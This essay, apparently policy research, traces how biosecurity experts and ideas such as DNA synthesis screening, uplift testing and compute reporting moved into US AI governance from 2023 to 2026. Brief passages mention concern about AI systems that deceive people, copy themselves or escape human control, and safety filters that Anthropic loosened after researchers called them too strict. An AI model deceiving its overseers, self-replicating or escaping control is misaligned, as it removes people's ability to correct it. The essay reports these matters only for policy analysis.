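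Fun GCAT's distinctive idea was to judge a sequence by what it does, and one provision of the framework loosely resembles it. In September 2024, OSTP clarified in the revision notes to its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) that suppliers needn't verify a customer who orders a sequence that technically counts as a concern but has no known capacity to cause disease or act as a toxin. However, suppliers had an obvious commercial reason to want fewer checks on harmless orders, and OSTP could have made the change without thinking about Fun GCAT.

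The number 50 is a more specific possible trace. The 2010 guidance dealt with stretches of 200 base pairs, while IARPA advertised that Fun GCAT's software worked on fewer than 50. In September 2023 Alstott, who had managed biosecurity research at IARPA, suggested 50 base pairs to the Senate as a possible minimum length for screening. He may have learned at IARPA that screening such short sequences was practical. But other specialists could have chosen the same round number, and Biden's order set no length.

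Fun GCAT's expertise could also reach AI testing without anyone changing jobs. In 2025 CAISI chose Signature Science, which had been one of Fun GCAT's five main contractors, to develop chemistry and biology benchmarks. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which helped test Fun GCAT's results, have since worked with OpenAI. A company or laboratory can keep its specialists together from one government programme to the next, so these contracts may have brought more of Fun GCAT's expertise into AI than any one person's career did.

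### The labs' letter to Congress

The letter of June 2026 is the clearest evidence that frontier labs adopted synthesis screening as a cause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Meta's chief AI officer signed it. They wanted Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and manufacturers of machines that make DNA, check orders and customers.

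They also asked for a legal duty to record orders, so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the first check. A patient attacker might split a dangerous sequence into pieces that look harmless alone, and records would help investigators link those orders.

The signatories based their case for urgency on AI, writing that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialties. This probably refers to a 2025 test by SecureBio and others, in which OpenAI's o3, now an old model, outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. If so, the labs got one of their main arguments from test results published by a biosecurity nonprofit.

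But the signatories called the evidence about present-day danger "genuinely mixed" and said that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". That let people with different views of AI sign the same letter, including Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI Snake Oil*, and Amodei, who had warned the Senate about AI and biological attacks in 2023.

David Relman is the only one of the fifteen movers on the published list of signatories, so Matheny, Alstott, Buchanan and Julias are not on it. The list also includes several former biodefense officials, such as Andy Weber, Kenneth Bernard and Gerald Parker, along with Tom Inglesby and Kevin Esvelt. Their signatures suggest that biosecurity experts supported the labs' request, but not that any of them worked for the labs or drafted the request.

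The Foundation for American Innovation organised the letter with another think tank, the Institute for Progress. They had a bipartisan screening bill to promote. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced it in February 2026, four months before the letter, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Congress had been hearing similar requests for years. In April 2024, the Office of Representative Julia Brownley (2024) published a letter that called for customer checks modelled on those of banks, and for regular tests in which outsiders would try to order dangerous sequences.

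Josh Wentzel, one of the letter's organisers, told Fortune (2026) that it would show lawmakers that AI companies and DNA sellers were equally concerned. He pointed out that the DNA industry had itself called for the measure. Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which sell synthetic DNA, signed the letter.

Companies that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to want a law, because their less careful competitors would have to pay for it too. There is also a security reason for a law. The Institute for Progress cites several exercises in which testers found that a determined buyer could get hazardous sequences from suppliers that screen badly or not at all.

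The labs' support drew more attention to a measure that biologists and DNA companies had developed without them. Within three weeks, Senator Ossoff quoted the labs' warning in a letter to the director of OSTP (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

Someone with a biosecurity background may have persuaded the labs to do this. Anjali Gopal was already at Anthropic when she signed NTI's July 2025 statement, which warned that AI could help attackers get past synthesis screening. Amodei signed the letter to Congress eleven months later. It is unclear whether she argued for screening before she joined Anthropic, whether the company already supported it, or whether she influenced Amodei's decision.

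### Who first asked for uplift tests?

By July 2024, controlled tests of uplift were common enough that Pannu and colleagues listed "human uplift studies" among the existing ways to test AI. They defined these as randomised trials in which people attempt a task with or without a model. The two small studies they reviewed had tested models from mid-2023, one with its safeguards removed.

Their paper is a thorough biosecurity argument for better AI tests, but it came too late to have introduced AI companies to uplift tests, which compare how people perform with and without a model. Anthropic suggested such a test in its first scaling policy, in 2023. RAND was running one by September of that year, when Alstott told senators it wasn't finished. Pannu and colleagues instead tried to change what the tests measured, from help with planning an attack to abilities that could start a pandemic.

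It is unclear who gave Anthropic the idea for the comparison. One possible source is the six-month study with biosecurity experts that Amodei described to the Senate in July 2023. Those experts must have been working with Anthropic by about the start of that year, well before it published the policy. If they suggested a control group and kept their existing jobs, the idea would have come from biosecurity without anyone moving.

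Control groups are routine in medicine, so Anthropic's own researchers could also have thought of using one. Finding the idea in a biosecurity document older than Anthropic's policy would therefore be weaker evidence of borrowing than finding graded containment there.

Gopal, the best-documented mover, can't have introduced uplift tests at Anthropic, because she was still at MIT in 2024, after Anthropic had published its policy. Her best-known earlier work, the WMDP benchmark, measures the knowledge a model contains, whereas an uplift test measures what a person can do with the model. She may have improved Anthropic's tests after she joined.

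Anthropic kept using such tests. In a trial of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, the company treated 80 percent as the score at which a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee using the model scored 91 percent, but the average score was below the threshold, according to CSIS. By 2025, the company was using what had been a research comparison to help decide on safeguards. Anthropic hasn't said who chose the 80 percent threshold.

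The order is harder to establish at the government institutes, because Stephanie Guerra's biographies don't include her start date at CAISI and it is unclear when CAISI or UK AISI first proposed an uplift test. Pannu and colleagues observed in July 2024 that neither government had released a standard method for evaluating AI models, but the institutes could have been running such tests privately by then.

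### Reporting duties for large AI models

On 19 April 2023 Matheny, by then head of RAND, testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. In his written statement, he proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He also wanted strong export controls on advanced chips, with exceptions for harmless uses if the chips could be slowed down remotely.

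On the same day, Alstott emailed his confidential plan for licensing advanced AI to people at the Omidyar Network. RAND's staff were publicly promoting a reporting requirement while one of them privately circulated a more demanding plan. The two proposals fit together, since a government can't license models it doesn't know about. But reporting was much easier to defend, and the White House adopted that part.

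There may well have been earlier proposals for reporting. After April, though, officials could hear about Matheny's without a private contact at RAND, because Defense Daily covered it. Others soon asked for stronger measures, including Altman, who supported licensing in testimony to another Senate subcommittee on 16 May, as CNAS (2023), a security think tank, noted the next day.

Matheny gave more detail on 22 June (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), when he and Dewey Murdick, another former IARPA official, appeared before the House science committee. Matheny again proposed reporting of clusters, training runs and models, and suggested limits including 1,000 AI chips for a cluster and 10^26 operations for a training run. He also wanted developers to assess the risks before training a model and test it before release.

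The June testimony strengthens the case that RAND influenced Biden's order, which used the same limit of 10^26 operations. Alstott could have heard that number from officials before he gave it to the Senate in September 2023, but Matheny had already published it in June, four months before Biden signed the order. Officials may still have suggested the number to RAND before June, or both may have taken it from another researcher.

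The limit for computing clusters changed much more. Matheny suggested 1,000 chips in June and Alstott suggested 10,000 in September, while the order's limit amounted to tens of thousands of chips, perhaps 100,000. If the White House started from RAND's proposal, it kept one limit and raised the other, perhaps a hundredfold. Someone in government must have had their own views about how many companies should have to report.

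The order also relied on the Defense Production Act, the law Matheny had named in April. This match is stronger evidence of his influence than a shared worry about AI, because someone could want reporting without knowing which law would permit it. But White House lawyers who wanted to require reporting without waiting for Congress would have had few laws to choose from, and might have found this one without his help.

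The idea may have originated in the White House, where Matheny and Alstott both worked before joining RAND. Matheny left in June 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and it is unclear whether he or Alstott had proposed reporting while in government. If they had, RAND might have been developing an idea that their former colleagues already knew. If they thought of it only at RAND, they would have been sending a new idea to their old employer, where their contacts could help get it considered.

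Evidence from insiders comes closest to settling this question. RAND and the Senate Commerce Committee letter, which repeats Politico's reporting, both say that RAND contributed to the order, but neither attributes the reporting requirement to RAND. RAND could have drafted the passages on DNA or model security instead.

### The results

Each row of the table pairs one idea with one move. The last row is different because Matheny and Alstott had already left the White House and tried to influence it from RAND. For that row, the first question is whether they held the idea before RAND helped with the order, and the White House counts as the new employer. For anyone joining the White House, the second question covers documents from the whole federal government.

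| Idea | Person and destination | Held before the move? | Absent there before? | Appeared there afterwards? | Credited by insiders or drafts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Matheny, to the White House | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Synthesis screening | Gopal, to Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Uplift testing | Gopal, to Anthropic | Unknown | No | Yes | Unknown |
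| Uplift testing | Guerra, to CAISI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reporting duties | Matheny and Alstott, to RAND | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Reporting duties | Matheny and Alstott, from RAND to the White House | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

Fifteen of the 24 answers are unknown. Five of the six rows have a "yes" for the idea appearing afterwards, including both cases where an older document shows that the mover didn't introduce it. Anyone who looked only at what happened after the person arrived would have got those two cases wrong.

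Of the three ideas, reporting duties offer the strongest case that the movers had influence. Nothing in the last row counts against it, and the shared number and legal basis are the kind of details people copy. Synthesis screening is the best documented of the three, and its history depends least on the movers.

### What the unknowns cost

Anyone who claims that a mover brought an idea has to supply the missing answers, because an unknown isn't partial evidence for the claim. If a White House memo from early 2023 had already proposed reporting large training runs, the strongest row in the table would look just like Matheny's row for synthesis screening, where the idea existed before he pressed for it. If a search of White House drafts found nothing before April 2023, the case for RAND would be much stronger. The published record is currently compatible with both possibilities.

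The unknowns don't show that movers were unimportant, either. Much of what a White House adviser or a safety researcher does happens in meetings and comments on other people's drafts. An employee who persuaded a chief executive to sign a letter might leave no public trace. The test is therefore better at catching false claims of influence than at finding unrecorded influence.

Even a row with three yeses would only show that the events happened in the right order. Many people proposed rules for AI in 2023 because ChatGPT had just made the technology hard to ignore. RAND and the White House could both have been responding to ChatGPT, in which case RAND's proposal would have come before the executive order without causing it. The same problem arises when an employer hires people who already fit its plans, because the new policy comes after the appointment but both result from an earlier decision.

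Unusual shared details help to separate influence from coincidence. Two groups that wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the existing ones could easily have picked the limit of 10^26 operations independently. It was several times more computing than anyone had used for a model in 2023, according to Alstott, and people who set such limits tend to choose powers of ten. A shared paragraph of unusual wording would be much better evidence of influence.

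### Records that would settle it

The most useful documents on the reporting duties would be RAND's drafts and the successive White House versions of section 4, with dates and names. In September 2024, Cruz gave RAND two weeks to identify everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. A full answer would show whom to interview. Alstott, Buchanan and Bruce Reed, who led the order's creation, could say when they first heard the proposal and from whom.

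Public records requests can produce this sort of evidence. The documents the Washington Examiner obtained about Buchanan show that Matheny hired him and what he was supposed to work on, which an ordinary biography would leave out. A request for emails between RAND and the officials who drafted section 4 might answer the fourth question for the order, although the government could withhold internal discussions.

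For synthesis screening, Julias could say whether OSTP consulted him or used Fun GCAT's results when writing its framework. Cameron could say who put screening into the 2022 biodefense strategy. The two think tanks behind the labs' letter presumably have the early drafts and the emails inviting the chief executives to sign. If Anthropic or OpenAI staff with biosecurity backgrounds arranged those signatures, the emails would probably show it.

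The history of uplift testing needs the most research. Anthropic could publish the drafts of its 2023 policy and name the biosecurity experts from its six-month study, with the jobs they held at the time. CAISI and UK AISI could release the dates of their first test plans and the names of the people who wrote them, without revealing hazardous details. A historian would then have to compare those dates with earlier biosecurity papers and with the plan writers' careers. Guerra could easily supply one missing fact by saying which month she started at CAISI.

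## What survived when people left: the US government in 2025 and 2026

After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the White House lost most of the people who had worked on biosecurity under President Biden. Their departure is a rough test of whether the government examined AI models for biological danger because particular people insisted on it or because it was part of an agency's job.

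The test is rough because Trump changed the policies as well as the staff. A programme might have ended because its supporters left, or because Trump didn't want it.

### What the White House lost

By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security. They coordinated the many federal agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave scientific advice to senior officials. The team shrank quickly under Trump, four former officials told The Washington Post for an August 2026 report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. The officials spoke anonymously, and people who have lost jobs or colleagues may exaggerate the damage. But three of the four had worked for both Trump and Biden, so party loyalty is a less likely motive.

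The White House removed everyone from its pandemic office, where Relman and Romanik had worked, and revived it only in spring 2026, when Ebola was spreading in Africa. It also shut a National Security Council unit for health security, probably the one Cameron had led. Reorganisations broke up the parts of ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats.

The White House then relied on a small, changing group of people. According to the former officials, the group included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field, and an Air Force doctor. The White House still seems to have got some expertise from outside organisations, through the fellow and the part-timer, though far less than before.

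The team disappeared so fast partly because the White House relied on borrowed staff. Biosecurity funding lasted better. The Council on Strategic Risks found that spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell only slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, although the administration has proposed further cuts.

### Orders and rules

In his first month, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was the basis for making companies report on their largest models. His replacement order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, told senior officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. The reporting duties were the best candidate for an idea that movers had brought into the White House, possibly from RAND. A new president could remove them by signing an order, which would have been much harder if Congress had passed them as law.

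Trump told officials to revise Biden's policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA by August 2025, but the new version had not appeared a year later. A White House official told the Post that the administration was strengthening the old policy, which the official called inadequate and technically limited. The two administrations seem to have agreed that suppliers should screen orders but disagreed about how. *Science* later ran a headline about new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, so the revision may have come out since then.

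One former official who had recently worked on outbreak policy thought the staff cuts had damaged the White House's ability to make lasting policy. The missed deadline is consistent with that view. But agencies often miss deadlines, and the administration might have struggled to agree on a stricter policy even with a full team.

Trump also replaced Biden's main memorandum on AI and national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI faster, and does not mention biological weapons. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. This requirement is meant more to stop a company or an enemy from switching off or altering a system that soldiers depend on than to stop AI from escaping human control.

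### Testing goes on, mostly in secret

The US AI Safety Institute fared better. Under Trump, it became CAISI in June 2025, then hired Signature Science to develop chemistry and biology benchmarks and advertised for a biologist to lead evaluations. In July 2026, Financial Express reported that the centre's work still covered the possible misuse of models to develop chemical or biological weapons. It was examining unreleased models and working with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI.

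Stephanie Guerra and Adam Russell, two of the movers who helped build the institute, have since gone elsewhere. CAISI's work on biological weapons therefore didn't depend on either of them staying. It could still have depended on them at the start, because an institute may continue work long after the person who proposed it has left.

Outsiders can see that CAISI kept its remit, signed contracts and advertised jobs, but they can see much less of its testing. In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to an online tracker entry, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). Companies would still submit models, but most results would stay private. Later that month, Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of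 OSTP, about these reports (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much biological testing it has done since June, or how well. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that even its published assessments, which covered Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, revealed little about its methods.

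The centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. The Associated Press reports that some of its staff have left. The centre had no part in Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July 2026 to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, although its parent department took part. According to MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent part of NIST. A president would then find it harder to close the centre.

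### The June 2026 order on testing before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the government a new role in testing AI models before release, and officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides with the help of classified tests, after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that operators of important infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

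The classified tests measure only a model's cyberattack and cyberdefence abilities. Trump's order doesn't mention biology, so a model excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. Biden's order covered biological weapons and made reporting compulsory, whereas Trump's relies on companies to volunteer and rules out using the framework to create a licensing system. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, while NIST, CAISI's parent, is only consulted, through the Commerce Department.

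Trump had removed most of Biden's system, but he then built a narrower one because the models had changed. When a new generation of models proved able to break into computer networks in spring 2026, officials accepted a kind of oversight they had previously rejected, the Post reported. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns although she was not usually involved in AI policy. Both took the danger seriously without having had careers in AI safety.

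Biological risks got no comparable response that spring, although AI companies had been warning about them for years. One likely reason is that a model can demonstrate hacking on a real network, while the best laboratory trial of biological uplift had given an unclear result. A Treasury secretary also has reason to worry about attacks on banks. By June the White House had few people whose job was to raise the same concerns about pathogens.

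Officials were paying more attention to biology by August. OpenAI held briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies, and Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House's cybersecurity office and a senior health official. OpenAI's briefings kept officials informed after most of the White House's own experts had left, but they also made officials more dependent on a company with a commercial interest in their decisions.

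### Burns, Fall and Raman

CAISI had three leaders between April and July 2026, and their careers had little in common. Collin Burns was an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He started as director on Monday 20 April, and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to the Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, which had been in a bitter dispute with the administration.

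*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the Commerce Department, which said it had chosen someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork and induction, and thanked him for his willingness to serve. The Post relied on anonymous sources, and the department had good reason to make the episode sound orderly. In both accounts, the government chose Burns and then dropped him almost immediately, but only the Post's sources explained why.

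The White House was still talking to Anthropic and wanted access to Mythos. On the Friday before Burns started, it described a meeting with Dario Amodei as "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Officials could deal with Anthropic as a supplier and still not want Burns, its former employee, to judge its models. That conflict-of-interest concern is reasonable, but the accounts of his removal mention no similar objection to his time at OpenAI.

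Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, was a much more traditional choice. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research and three at OSTP, where he worked on defence programmes and national security, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. He then ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Before returning to government, he spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies. His career took him from the White House to AI testing, but he seems to have brought experience managing government science rather than a view about AI risk or biosecurity.

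In June, while Fall was director of CAISI, the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and he reportedly took part in the talks about restoring access. He resigned in July, after three months in the job. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though one official said the appointment had been temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, his resignation is weak evidence of a disagreement.

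Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November, according to the Associated Press.

In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this to The Information, which did not name them. If one of them works on biology, the move could restore some of the expertise the White House lost in 2025. Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

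The centre kept biological weapons in its remit under all three directors, though none of them came from biosecurity. This suggests that the subject's inclusion didn't depend on who was in charge.

### Jay Clayton's remit

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI, and put Jay Clayton in charge. Clayton had been Director of National Intelligence since 3 August, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Before that he was the federal prosecutor for the Southern District of New York, and during Trump's first term he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

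Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Trump's announcement, which was about keeping the United States ahead and protecting Americans' interests and did not mention biology. The only evidence that Clayton's remit covers biology comes from a charter that The Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained. According to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of Politico's report, the charter singles out biosecurity and threats to the water supply as risks. The health department is also a member of the group.

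The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and recommend what the government should do. Wiles can extend its term or give its work to another agency. Clayton can use the report to raise biosecurity with the president, but the reported charter gives him no biological testing programme. His own office, ODNI, also lost its biological threats unit in the earlier reorganisations.

In his first public remarks as head of the force, Clayton argued that the United States would face greater risks, particularly from its adversaries, if it wasn't first in AI. In September, he had also rejected calls for a pause, pointing out that other countries were still developing AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

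Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk as a source of ideas for governing AI. He used to run the SEC, so he may bring financial regulators' habits into AI policy, much as others may have brought habits from biology.

The charter also asks the force to consider a law that would require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Unlike the reports Biden's order required, these reports would come only after something had gone wrong. The administration was considering the law after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed a series of cyber incidents involving their models, so those incidents could explain the proposal even if the people who worked on Biden's order had no influence on it.

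### Other reasons why testing continued

Junior staff may have stayed at CAISI when their leaders left. The scientists who design and run tests are often ordinary employees, unlike White House staff on loan. If the same scientists were still testing models for biological danger in 2026, their ideas may have survived because they stayed. A list of the centre's chemistry and biology staff, with the dates they joined, would help to show whether this happened.

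Mythos and GPT-5.6 were also better at advanced biological research than earlier models, so an agency that might have lost interest in testing the 2024 models had more reason to test the 2026 ones.

AI companies also kept testing, regardless of who was president. OpenAI brought more than 50 government experts to its headquarters in July 2025 to discuss biological defence, and later asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Anthropic kept its filters for dangerous biological questions, though it loosened them in August 2026 after researchers complained that they were too strict. These companies gave CAISI models to test and a reason to exist, so it might have survived even if few people in government cared about it.

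### What the change of president supports

Testing AI for biological misuse outlasted the administration that had promoted it, which gives some support to the view that the people who moved brought biosecurity norms into AI. By then, companies and a standing office were doing the testing, so it no longer depended on White House support. But its survival doesn't show who introduced it. The companies' biosecurity staff also stayed when the president changed, so it doesn't show how much the testing depended on them either.

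The compulsory reports and the concern with AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves disappeared when Trump revoked Biden's order, and his June order included neither. This fits the view that people who moved between institutions brought AI-risk framing into national security. Those ideas seem to have needed sympathetic people near the president. However, Trump's officials returned to testing models before release once they saw models break into networks, so part of the framing could come back without the people who first brought it.

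If the people who moved mattered mainly because they belonged to a community with shared training, funders and worries, their work should have continued wherever they went next. Much of it seems to have continued, judging by Guerra's job at RAND and the signatures on NTI's statement. But former officials of every kind join think tanks and sign statements, so these examples support the community explanation less than they first appear to.

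The June order and CAISI's survival are the best evidence for the view that institutions respond to danger no matter who works for them. The strongest evidence against it is the White House biosecurity team. AI models were getting better at biology throughout 2025, and the government was still responsible for defending the country against biological attack, yet the White House sometimes had nobody working only on biosecurity. Institutions seem to respond much more reliably to a danger that has already appeared, such as a hacked network or an Ebola outbreak, than to one that experts expect.

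### After Burns

Burns tried to move directly from a frontier lab into government AI testing, which few of the people covered here have done. His removal makes the same move riskier for others. Lab employees have to resign before they take a government post, so someone in his position could give up one job and lose the new one in the same week.

Former Anthropic employees have the most reason to worry. Anthropic employs people who test models for biological weapons risks, a skill that a government testing centre needs. If the White House excludes former Anthropic employees, it will probably choose more people like Fall, who know how government works but have less experience of building or testing AI models. The centre would then rely more on AI companies to explain their own models.

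The obstacle may not last. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the administration as partly a clash of personalities, so people who get along better could end it. Whether ties to a company disqualify a candidate can also depend on who is president. The Biden administration accepted Paul Christiano at the same institute despite his time as an Anthropic trustee.

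The government still wants outside experts. In June 2026, Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, and gave officials 120 days to start setting up a reserve of experts from outside government who could help with AI and national security. A reserve might suit people who don't want to give up their jobs for a post they could lose within days. But the US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme launched in December 2025, had brought in only 10 people by June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).
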